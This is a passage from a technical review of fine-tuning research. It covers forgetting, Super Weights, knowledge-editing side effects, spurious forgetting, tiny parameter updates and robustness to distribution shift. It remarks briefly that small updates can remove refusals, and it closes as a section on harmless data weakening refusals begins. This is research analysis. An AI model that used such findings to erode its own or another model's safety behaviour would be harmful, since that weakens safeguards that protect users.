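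Supervised training on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In a related experiment, supervised training on data from a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. So supervised training doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, if the answers it trains on suit the model.

The same arithmetic may explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. If a model writes many answers and keeps only the correct ones, those answers occur in the same proportions as the oracle's. Supervised data may come from a very different source. In the language experiments, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers.

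Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training because it can push a model away from wrong answers. To separate this from the effect of training on the model's own answers, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task. The two that trained on the model's own answers forgot little and the two that trained on outside answers forgot more, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers.

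A theorem also shows that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the fully correct model closest to the original. However, its measure of closeness has p and q swapped, which predicted forgetting slightly less well, and real neural networks don't generally meet its conditions.

None of this proves that KL divergence itself causes forgetting. Longer or harsher training tends to increase both, so some correlation is expected. But such training also moves the weights further, and weight change was a much weaker predictor of forgetting, so longer or harsher training can't fully explain the correlation. The oracle experiment is an intervention, but it changed the labels, which also affect everything else about training. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger shift on the new task would disrupt old knowledge,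 and that they haven't tested the relationship in the largest models.

A model can also forget without any KL divergence on the new task. Suppose the new task is chemistry, and the model has a memory slot that it uses only for history questions. Corrupting that slot would damage its history answers and leave its chemistry answers unchanged. Training on chemistry would be unlikely to corrupt the slot, which may be why the measure works well in practice.

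### What each side has shown about cause

Testing whether sparsity protects old abilities requires changing the density of an update while keeping the rest of the training the same. The 32-bit runs come closest to this test, with density rising to nearly 100% and performance staying the same. But Shenfeld and colleagues describe the result in a single sentence, without figures or separate scores for old and new tasks. A large difference in forgetting would be surprising, since rounding hides only tiny changes, but a curve showing the trade-off between old and new tasks in both formats would settle the question.

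It would also help to run the opposite experiment, with supervised fine-tuning on only the weights that reinforcement learning changed. If the model still forgot a lot, neither the number of weights nor their location would explain reinforcement learning's advantage. If it forgot much less than under a random mask of the same density, that would be evidence that the locations Zhu and colleagues describe help protect against forgetting. So far, they have shown that the pretrained weights influence where visible changes appear, and Mukherjee and colleagues have shown that the model can learn the new skill without changes to the other weights.

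There is stronger evidence that training on a model's own answers reduces forgetting than that changing fewer weights does, because Shenfeld and colleagues varied the answers and the algorithm separately. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training on such answers is also associated with sparser updates, so sparsity and low forgetting could both result from the same training data.

This conclusion applies to sparsity that arises by itself in reinforcement learning but may not extend to sparsity that researchers impose. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, full fine-tuning forgot far more than sparse memory finetuning. Both methods learned the new facts about equally well, so they presumably moved the models' outputs on those facts by similar amounts, as measured by KL divergence. If so, KL divergence on the new facts can't explain the gap in forgetting, which probably comes from the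 choice of which weights to change.

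## How can changing very few weights damage the whole model?

Some single weights affect almost everything a language model computes, so changing only a few weights can damage the whole model. Editing one fact can also change the model's outputs about unrelated facts, and these side effects add up over many edits. Training on new facts can shift the model's internal representations of many old facts in the same direction, so that it answers questions about them wrongly even though it still stores the right answers.

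### One weight that affects every prediction

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set just one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero, and the model could no longer write meaningful text. They call a weight with this effect a Super Weight.

The Super Weight's influence comes from its position. A feed-forward layer expands a token's representation into a longer list of numbers, then multiplies that list by a matrix called the down projection to return it to its original length. Each output of the down projection is a sum of products, one weight times one input. In an early layer of Llama-7B, the Super Weight multiplies an unusually large input. If, for example, ordinary inputs are about 0.1 and ordinary weights about 0.02, each ordinary product is about 0.002, and 10,000 of them add up to at most about 20. An input of 100 multiplied by a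 weight of 1 would add 100 to the same sum.

The resulting value, called the super activation, persists because a transformer adds each layer's output to a running total instead of replacing the total. In Llama-7B, the super activation keeps the same size and position through all later layers, whatever the prompt. Removing the Super Weight shrinks the super activation by 75%, so every later layer receives a very different input from the one it received in pretraining.

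| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super Weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super Weight set to zero, super activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the Super Weight, but removing all 7,000 did little harm. Without the Super Weight, the model gave much more probability to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. With the Super Weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

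Restoring the super activation by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so Yu and colleagues conclude that it explains only part of the Super Weight's influence. The true share may be lower, because two of the seven scores could be copying errors. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the restored model matches the original to a hundredth of a point, but on the other five tests it remains far below and recovers only about 31% of the loss. The Super Weight also contributes to the same output for every other token, which may account for some of the remaining damage.

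Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three Super Weights, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. For two models, the fine-tuned chat versions have their Super Weights in the same places as the pretrained versions.

These weights are an extreme case of the high-curvature weights discussed earlier, but setting a weight to zero is a much larger change than fine-tuning usually makes. Yu and colleagues also multiplied the Super Weights by factors between 0 and 3, and found that moderate increases slightly improved accuracy. In Llama-7B, for example, the WinoGrande score rose from 70.0% to 71.1%. So a sparse update that changes a Super Weight will not necessarily break the model.

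Larger groups of weights can be critical too. *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) scored the importance of each weight in LLaMA-2-7B during further training on six languages. Removing the highest-scoring 3% raised perplexity from 7.7 to 15,738 on English and from 6.8 to 115,398 on Arabic. Removing a random 3% raised it only to 8.4 on English and 7.9 on Arabic, and removing the lowest-scoring 3% had almost no effect.

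An earlier study, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023), identified the weights that changed least when the model was fine-tuned on six languages. Disturbing 1% of the weights, chosen from this group, raised perplexity to nearly 100,000. Disturbing the weights that had changed most did about as much harm as disturbing random ones. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have barely changed some of the most critical weights, but a mask chosen by another rule might include them.

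### Large weights are not necessarily Super Weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the removal test on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026). The five models whose Super Weight positions came from the original work all broke down. Setting two weights in OLMo-1B to zero raised its perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

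OLMo-7B's perplexity rose just as sharply, from 9.59 to 42,024, but the model still answered 60.5% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, down from 73.3%. ARC-Easy only requires the model to score the right answer above three others, which it can apparently do even when it can no longer predict ordinary text. A study that measures forgetting only with multiple-choice questions could therefore miss severe damage.

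In the other five models, the researchers set the two largest down-projection weights to zero, and almost nothing changed, even in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose largest weights, at 1.20, exceed OLMo-1B's 0.83. They conclude that not all language models have Super Weights. But no model went through both tests, so the five unaffected models could have Super Weights that are not their largest weights. The original method looks for unusually large inputs and outputs of the down projection and needs only one prompt. Running it on those five models would largely settle the question.

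### Training only the influential weights

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn by changing only its most influential weights. They trained OLMo-1B on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions, passing through the data three times, and tested it on other questions from the same set:

| Weights trained in OLMo-1B | Number trained | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
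| "Super Weights" | 100 | 25.30% |
| "Super Weights" | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| "Super Weights" | 8,192 | about 25% |
| "Super Weights" and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.59% |
| Random down-projection weights | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on the down projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training 100 of a model's 1.28 billion weights reduced it to guessing on the task it was trained for. OLMo-7B's score also fell, from 73.3% to about 26%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights as in one of the failed runs, in the same kind of layer, did not cause a collapse, so neither sparsity nor the choice of layer explains it. These results show that an update can do serious damage even if it changes very few weights.

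It is less clear what made the chosen weights so fragile. Yu and colleagues list only two Super Weights in OLMo-1B, so almost all of the 100 to 8,192 trained weights were not Super Weights. The paper gives two accounts of how the researchers chose them. The methods section describes ranking weights by size, while the limitations section describes using unusually large activations, as in the original method. The second account is hard to reconcile with the paper's search, which found only 58 different positions in 1,000 texts, too few even for the 100 weights in the smallest run.

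If the trained weights were chosen by size, most of them were large but not Super Weights, and removing thousands of large weights from Llama-7B had done little harm. Training the two real Super Weights may have caused the collapse, or training may have moved the other large weights to values that do more harm than removing them would. Training only the two Super Weights in one run and all the other weights in another would help distinguish these explanations.

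The learning rate is another possible cause. Every run used 0.0001, but the same step has a larger effect on weights with larger inputs. The change in a layer's output is the change in the weight times its input, so a step of 0.0001 changes the output by 0.00001 if the input is 0.1 and by 0.01 if the input is 100. Each run had about 420 steps, which could move a weight by up to about 0.04 and change the output by up to about 4 if the input is 100.

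The trained weights changed by 8.19% on average and by as much as 30.89%. In one of the runs that included neighbours, the training loss rose from 2.00 to 201.92, a sign that the steps were too large. A smaller learning rate might have prevented the collapse, so the experiment shows that these weights are easy to ruin, but it doesn't show that training them safely is impossible.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which large weights produce large activations, then large gradients, then even larger updates. They don't claim to have proved this. The explanation also fits their optimizer poorly, since AdamW largely cancels differences in gradient size. The damage seems more likely to occur because each step changes the output more.

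The random-weight result comes from one seed and one model. The 38-point gap between the random and the chosen weights is too large to attribute to the seed, but the random weights' 3.5-point gain over the untrained model is less certain. The comparison with LoRA is also unreliable. LoRA on the attention layers scores 66.88% on OLMo-1B and 77.3% on OLMo-7B in the main results, but averages 62.90% and 66.05% over ten seeds. The ten-seed average is below the untrained model's 73.3% on OLMo-7B and below the random weights' score on OLMo-1B.

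### How edits to single facts affect other facts

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a model, such as where a company has its headquarters, without retraining the model on a large dataset. Many methods do this by changing one or a few feed-forward matrices. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported that such localized edits can make a whole model collapse.

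A simple version of the arithmetic shows how this could happen. Call the matrix's input for the edited fact the key. The smallest change to the matrix that produces the desired change in its output for this key is

delta = desired change × key / (key · key)

Each row of the delta is the key multiplied by one entry of the desired change and divided by key · key. With a key of (2, 1) and a desired change of (5, −10), key · key is 5, and the rows of the delta are (2, 1) and (−4, −2). The rows are multiples of each other, so the delta has rank one, but it changes all four weights.

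A rank-one edit is thus local to one matrix but usually dense within it, as Subramanian and colleagues note when they compare rank-one updates with changes to single weights. Changing every entry of one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is a density of only 0.24% in a model with 7 billion weights, but it could affect every input to the matrix. For another input x, the output changes by

side effect = desired change × (key · x) / (key · key)

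An input of (1, −2) has no overlap with the key, (2, 1), so its output stays the same. The output for (1, 2) changes by 80% of the desired amount, although the edit was meant for a different fact. The output for (20, 10), which is ten times the key, changes by ten times the desired amount. If a key is short compared with other inputs that overlap with it, even one edit can do widespread damage. Editing methods can adjust the formula to protect common inputs, but avoiding every overlap is hard.

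Small side effects can also accumulate. Suppose each edit changes the output for some unrelated fact by 1% of the size of the desired change. After 100 edits, the total change is typically about 10% if the side effects point in random directions, because they partly cancel, and 100% if they all point in the same direction. Side effects are more likely to point in the same direction when the edits have similar keys or similar desired changes, for example because they all concern the same kind of fact.

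The same arithmetic may help explain the forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues found when they merged one LoRA after another, since those updates were also dense and low-rank.

### When old facts become hidden

Fine-tuning can also stop a model from using knowledge it still has. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, showed this with invented biographies, which gave them full control over what the model knew. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 people, including their birthdays, universities and employers, then trained it to answer questions about those people. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

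Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were still stored in the weights, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at different points in training and briefly retrained them on questions about half of the original people. They then tested the copies on the other half, whose details did not appear in the retraining data. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the copies taken in the first 150 steps and was still 96% for the copy taken at the end, so those facts must have survived in the weights. They call such a loss spurious forgetting and attribute it to the model losing its ability to apply its stored knowledge to the task.

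The first 150 steps changed the weights in directions close to those of the earlier question-answering training, and in effect undid that training. Later steps changed them in very different directions, especially in the bottom layers, which process the input first. Changes in the model's internal representations also appeared to start in these layers and spread upwards.

The researchers therefore tried freezing the bottom layers. This raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that didn't store old data reached at most 22%. But 44% is far below the original accuracy, so freezing prevented only part of the loss.

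Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, explain how a single shift can hide many facts at once. They built a very small network that links each fact's key, a list of 128 numbers, to one of 32 possible answers. Each key combines a part shared by all facts with a part unique to that fact. The network first learned 128 facts with answers in one half of the 32 (group A) and 128 with answers in the other half (group B). It then learned 128 new facts, all with answers in group B's half.

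Learning a new fact also moves the network's internal representations of the old facts, by an amount that depends on how much their keys overlap. Because every key has a part in common, the overlap between any two keys is about the same, α, which was 0.5 in the main experiments. For small steps,

movement of an old fact's representation ≈ −α × average error signal of the new facts

with the learning rate setting the size of each step. At first, all the new facts need a similar correction, towards group B's half of the answers, so their error signals add up. The effects of the unique parts of the keys mostly cancel. All the old representations move together, and their positions relative to each other barely change.

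Suppose that, for a question from group A, the network scores the right answer 8, the next-best answer in the same half 5, and the best answer in the other half 4. If the shift adds 6 to the score of every answer in the other half, the best of those now scores 10. The network picks it and gets the question wrong, even though the right answer still has the highest score in its own half.

This happened to most of group A. At the lowest point, accuracy was 17%, but for 93% of the facts, the right answer still ranked first among the 16 answers in its half, compared with about 6% by chance. Removing the part of the weight change that acted on the common part of the keys raised accuracy from 17% to 100%.

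These figures come from the tiny network, but a small transformer trained on invented biographies showed a similar pattern. At its lowest point, the transformer recalled 12% of the facts in group A, though the right answer ranked first among the answers in its half for 86% of them.

In both models, many of the old facts later came back even though training continued only on new ones. Palit and colleagues attribute this to normalization, which rescales each representation to a fixed length. Because that length is fixed, a large shift leaves less room for the part that identifies each fact. Once the network has learned to tell the new facts apart, the shift interferes with them too, so training reduces it.

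After about 1,000 steps, the tiny network answered 55% of group A's questions correctly. Removing the shared part of the weight change raised this to 91%, but the shared shift can't explain the remaining loss. As training continued, small changes specific to each fact accumulated and slowly erased information. Blocking the shared shift throughout training prevented the sudden collapse, but accuracy after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the block. Preventing spurious forgetting therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will remember more in the long run.

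Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts about either invented people or real products. In both cases, the model became much worse at recalling facts it had learned earlier. With invented people, recall partly recovered as training continued, but with real products it kept falling.

The researchers then removed the strongest rank-one component from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random rank-one matrix of the same size made no difference. The edit also removed some of the new knowledge, but it did more than undo training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new facts.

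One component of the update was therefore preventing the model from recalling many old facts that it still stored. This is causal evidence, but it comes from a single pretrained model. The two kinds of new facts also differed in several ways, so it is less certain why only one of them allowed recovery.

Zheng and colleagues produced the original collapse by ordinary fine-tuning, as did Palit and colleagues. Neither team tested whether a sparse update can cause a shared shift, but the mechanism doesn't require many weights to change. If a weight receives nearly the same input for every fact, changing it alters the output in the same way for all of them. A Super Weight is an extreme example, because the super activation it creates is the same for every prompt.

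### Large changes in behaviour from 13 numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how training very few parameters can change a model's behaviour. The team used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Training one parameter raised the model's accuracy by about 4 points from 76%. Training 13, which take up 26 bytes, raised it to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

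Their method, TinyLoRA, starts by finding the strongest directions of each weight matrix. It then changes the matrix by

delta = U × Σ × (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) × Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the r strongest directions and how strong they are, and each P is a small random r × r matrix. The method keeps all of these fixed and trains only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Several weight matrices can share these numbers, so the total number trained can be as low as 13.

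Each trained number affects nearly every entry of the matrices that use it, so this is not a sparse update. It still shows that limiting the number of trained values does not limit how much behaviour can change, so unwanted changes, such as a loss of refusals, are also possible.

The type of training made a large difference. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to fit every detail of the supplied answers, while reinforcement learning mainly has to learn which answers earn a reward.

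The gain from 76% to 91% may overstate how much the model learned about mathematics. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and training 13 parameters raises this to 91.8%, a gain of only 3.6 points. The 88.2% comes from another team's evaluation, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format. The researchers also note that Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems.

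But the improvement extended beyond GSM8K. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests, most of them much harder, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, compared with 55.2% with full fine-tuning. So training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether the model forgot anything else.

Training fewer numbers doesn't even keep the weights close to their starting values. In the version of TinyLoRA tested in *How Low Can You Go* (2026), all the matrices use the same set of u trained numbers. One step of the Adam optimizer changes the small matrix in brackets by a distance of about

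learning rate × r × √u

A smaller u therefore shortens each step, but a larger learning rate can compensate, as it can with a mask. Training so few numbers greatly reduces the number of directions in which the weights can move, but it doesn't limit how far they can move.

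## Does a sparse update hold up better on unfamiliar data?

Training a well-chosen part of a model often gives higher accuracy on unfamiliar data than ordinary full fine-tuning, but a poor choice can give much lower accuracy. Some dense methods that keep the weights close to their pretrained values are at least as robust as sparse updates, so robustness doesn't require sparsity.

A sparse update might help in three ways, and a method can achieve one without the others. It might reduce overfitting, so that a model trained on few examples does better on new examples of the same kind. The stability bound discussed earlier concerns only this first benefit. A sparse update might also help on out-of-distribution data, and it might preserve the ability to do other tasks, as masked training did for CLIP. Papers on this subject often use evidence for one of these benefits to support claims about another.

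### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning of image classifiers with linear probing, which trains only a new final layer, called the head. Linear probing is an extreme case of a sparse update because it changes none of the pretrained weights. The researchers tested both methods on ten shifts between training and test data. In one, models trained on sketches had to label photographs, clip art and paintings from the same categories.

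| Average accuracy | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A network with three weights shows how training can help on familiar data and hurt elsewhere. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies this by the head, v. The correct output is always x₁ + x₂. The feature weights are already perfect after pretraining, b₁ = b₂ = 1, but the head is new and starts at 0.5 instead of 1. In every training example, x₂ happens to be 0.

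The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, so training never changes b₂. The error on the training data reaches zero once v × b₁ = 1. With very small steps of plain gradient descent, v² − b₁² also keeps its starting value of −0.75, which determines where full fine-tuning ends:

| Weights trained | v | b₁ | b₂ | Output for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 (correct answer: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
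| All | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.83 |
| b₁ only | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three versions fit the training data perfectly. But under full fine-tuning, b₁ makes part of the correction that the head should have made, so the head stops at 0.83, which is too small for the unchanged b₂. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Features change in the directions that the training data cover and stay the same in the others, so one head no longer suits both. Training b₁ alone changes as few weights as training the head alone, but it gives the worst answer of the three.

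If the head starts at 1, there is no error to correct, so training changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tried training the head first and then the whole network. On one dataset of animal photographs, this changed the features about a twentieth as much as ordinary full fine-tuning. The resulting update is dense, but on average the network was more accurate than with linear probing on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

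Real networks fit the theory less closely than the example does. On the animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, as predicted, but the difference was not large (an average distance of 0.0188 against 0.0167). Full fine-tuning also did worse than linear probing on unfamiliar data, with 61.3% accuracy against 67.1%, even when the researchers stopped training early and used the unfamiliar test data to choose the stopping point.

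Linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning on the two shifts where the new data were most like the training data. On CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of CIFAR-10, it scored 82.7% and full fine-tuning scored 92.3%. Its largest advantage was when the models were trained on sketches and tested on other kinds of image, where it scored 79.7% and full fine-tuning scored 55.5%. It also did better on new sketches, by 89.4% to 84.5%, so some of that advantage probably reflects less overfitting.

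### The best layers to train depend on the shift

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained a model on a large dataset, then fine-tuned one block of layers at a time, with the rest frozen, on a small labelled set of a different kind. They tested it on more data of that second kind. This measures how well a model adapts to a shift it has seen examples of, which is easier than coping with an unseen one.

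| What changed in the data | No fine-tuning | All layers | Best part | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur and other corruption (CIFAR-10) | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | first block |
| Different kinds of object within each class (Entity-30) | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | a middle block |
| Labels in reverse order (CIFAR-10) | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | last layer |
| Tissue images from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 86.2% | 92.3% | 95.6% | embedding layer |
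| Satellite images of other regions and years (FMoW) | 35.5% | 38.9% | 44.9% | last three blocks |

The last two rows use a CLIP model whose embedding layer, which turns image patches into lists of numbers, holds less than 1% of the image encoder's weights, while three of its attention blocks together hold about a quarter. So both the best density and the best location varied, and training the wrong layers could cancel the benefit. On the tissue images, training the last three blocks gave 87.5%, barely better than no fine-tuning.

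The pattern makes sense if a shift affects only one stage of the computation. The first layers can learn to undo a blur, and the rest of the network then works as before. If someone reverses the labels, the features are still right and only the last layer has to change. To test this, the researchers added random noise to the weights of one block and then retrained different parts of the network. With noise in the first block, retraining that block gave 92.5% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for retraining everything and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer.

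In another experiment, the researchers updated the model on unlabelled test images, one at a time. Its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs was 46.5% without updates. When the updates accumulated from image to image, training all the layers reduced accuracy to 1.8%, while training only the first block raised it to 49.0%. When the researchers reset the model after every image, training all the layers did slightly better than training only the first block (47.8% against 46.7%). Freezing layers helped here by stopping damage from building up, but it had no advantage for a single small update.

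Choosing the best block required a separate training run for each block and labelled examples of the new data. The best block's advantage over full fine-tuning shrank when Lee and colleagues used AdamW, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 it also shrank with more training images. They also tried training every layer, but with larger steps in layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. This matched or beat ordinary full fine-tuning on all seven datasets they tested, but usually did worse than training the best single block.

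### Small datasets

In *Raise a Child in Large Language Model*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021) tested masks on language models that classify text. One version of their Child-Tuning method trains a fixed 10–30% of the weights, chosen for high Fisher information on the new task. It raised the average score of BERT-large, a model with 340 million weights, from 78.4 to 79.9 across four tests and ten random seeds. With only 1,000 training examples per task, the average over eight tasks rose from 72.3 to 74.5. These results support the claim that masks reduce overfitting.

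Most of that benefit came from the choice of weights. A fixed random mask improved on full fine-tuning by only 0.2 points, and a mask of the weights with the lowest Fisher information was 5.3 points worse.

The evidence that sparse updates hold up better on unfamiliar data is weaker than it looks. Xu and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 examples from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and then tried it on five other datasets. Child-Tuning, which updates only some of the parameters, raised the average score on those datasets by 1.5 points, but it also raised the MNLI score by 1.3. When they trained on SNLI, a similar dataset, both gains were 0.8 points. Child-Tuning was slightly better on nearly every dataset, and the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar data hardly changed.

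Child-Tuning also kept BERT's features more useful for other tasks than full fine-tuning did. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, froze it, and trained a simple classifier on top for each of four other tasks. The average score was 59.0 after full fine-tuning and 66.0 after Child-Tuning. A version that draws a new random mask at every step scored 63.5, although it has probably changed nearly every weight by the end of training. The features therefore didn't need a sparse final update to stay more useful.

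Mixout (Lee, Cho and Kang, 2019) is another method of this kind. At each training step, it temporarily swaps a random 70–90% of the weights for their pretrained values and trains the rest. In the paper's simplified analysis, this acts like a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. The penalty's strength is proportional to p / (1 − p), where p is the share of weights swapped, so raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 makes it almost four times as strong. The swapped weights differ from step to step, so the final update is generally dense.

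The researchers fine-tuned BERT-large 20 times on each of four small datasets. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, using Mixout to swap 70% of the weights raised the average score from 38.8 to 57.4, but the best score fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.1. Mixout mostly made training more reliable, and the average rose because one run failed completely instead of seven. If a successful run scores about 60 and a failed one 0, then 13 successes in 20 give an average of 39, and 19 give 57. On SST-2, a much larger dataset, Mixout made almost no difference (93.5 against 93.4).

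Some of these failures may simply have come from BERT's original optimizer, which left out Adam's usual bias correction and so made the first step about three times too large. The correction can be restored while still updating every parameter. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) found that restoring it made no significant difference on the full MNLI dataset, but Xu and colleagues list its omission among the causes of poor results on small datasets.

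### Averaging with the original weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, offer the strongest evidence that robustness doesn't require sparsity. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes all of CLIP's weights and then moves each one part of the way back:

new weights = old weights + α × delta

WiSE-FT's recommended setting, α = 0.5, halves every change that fine-tuning made to the weights, so the update stays dense. On six distribution shifts, including satellite images from other regions and video frames, this raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model, while accuracy on familiar data fell by at most 0.3 points. Across five variants of ImageNet, such as sketches and sculptures, WiSE-FT improved accuracy by 1 to 9 points over the original CLIP models, and its accuracy on ImageNet itself matched or exceeded that of full fine-tuning.

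Training only CLIP's final classifier, by contrast, raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered average accuracy on the five variants from 73.3% to 71.8%, even though the whole image encoder stayed frozen. CLIP normally builds its classifier from written descriptions of the classes, and replacing it with one fitted to photographs may have caused the drop.

WiSE-FT needs a reasonable classifier to average with. For models that lack one, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses a head trained by linear probing. Averaging may also preserve performance on other tasks less well than a well-chosen sparse update, as it did when Huang and colleagues tried both on Llama.

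### What newer work adds

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly extends these methods. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies WiSE-FT to Gemma-2-2B. Fine-tuning on worked solutions makes a model's answers less varied, and averaging the fine-tuned weights with earlier ones restores some variety without lowering the accuracy of single attempts. After training on a general reasoning dataset, the averaged model was also more likely to solve AIME competition problems within a given number of attempts. These results show that dense averaging can benefit a language model, but more varied answers don't necessarily mean greater robustness to distribution shift.

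*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) introduces GMixout, a version of the earlier method Mixout, and compares it with several dense methods, including model soups, which average the weights of many fine-tuned models. Several recent papers treat model soups as an upper bound on robustness. For the largest model, the paper compares GMixout only with LoRA, because full fine-tuning needs more memory than a consumer graphics card has.

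Training few parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) cites Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that LoRA is less robust on out-of-distribution data at low rank. A sparse update isn't limited to low rank, which might be an advantage. But in the paper's "out-of-distribution" test, a language model has to recognise handwritten digits presented as text, which measures how well it learns a strange new task rather than how robust it is. In *Beyond LoRA*, Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026) made LoRA itself sparser and found accuracy competitive with baselines that train equally many parameters. They emphasise that their method takes up to 10% less training time and 15% less memory.

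### A score of exactly zero

Nair and Tao (2026), in *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, report the most dramatic failure of full fine-tuning on unfamiliar data. They trained five small language models on 10,000 mathematics problems from a dataset called OrcaMath, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA (a LoRA variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately). These are the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B:

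| Test | Original model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrcaMath | 25.00% | 35.60% | 36.00% | 35.80% |
| GSM8K | 35.63% | 38.59% | 39.27% | 39.35% |
| MATH | 24.26% | 22.52% | 26.00% | 25.42% |
| SVAMP | 2.33% | 0.00% | 1.00% | 1.33% |

SVAMP consists of short arithmetic word problems, reworded to catch models that rely on superficial cues. They are generally easier than GSM8K problems. A model that solves more than a third of GSM8K should solve far more than 2% of SVAMP, so the SVAMP scores measured before fine-tuning were probably wrong, most likely because the scoring program failed to find answers in the form the model gave them.

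Nair and Tao give one example of faulty reasoning. Asked how many of 23 chocolates are milk chocolate if 12 are dark, the fully fine-tuned model added the numbers and answered 35. But a model that always added would still get the addition problems right. A problem with the answer format explains a score of exactly zero better than a loss of arithmetic does, especially since the same model had improved on GSM8K. Reading the answers, or rescoring them with a more lenient program, would show which explanation is right.

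The differences are also tiny. Qwen's percentages are consistent with a 300-question test on which the original model got seven right, DoRA four, LoRA three and full fine-tuning none. If LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally good, the three correct answers between them would all be LoRA's about one time in eight. On OLMo-1B and Gemma-2B, full fine-tuning had the best SVAMP scores. The MATH results are better evidence that full fine-tuning did Qwen some harm, since it lowered the model's score on these competition problems by 1.7 points while LoRA raised it by the same amount. None of these results test the effect of sparsity, because LoRA and DoRA also produce dense updates.

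Nair and Tao nevertheless describe the zero as "Catastrophic Forgetting of Safety" and conclude that regulated industries must use methods such as LoRA to keep their models compliant. SVAMP contains no harmful requests, and other researchers use it as an ordinary arithmetic test, for example alongside GSM8K in *SparseLoRA* (2025). All four of Nair and Tao's tests are in mathematics, so they did not measure whether any of the models became more willing to help with something dangerous.

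## Do refusals and other safety behaviour survive sparse fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Sparse updates might preserve more refusals, but researchers have rarely tested them against dense ones. Most of the evidence concerns LoRA, which produces dense updates. LoRI, which adds sparse masks to LoRA, preserved refusals better, but it masks LoRA's small matrices, not the model's own weights.

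### How harmless data weaken refusals

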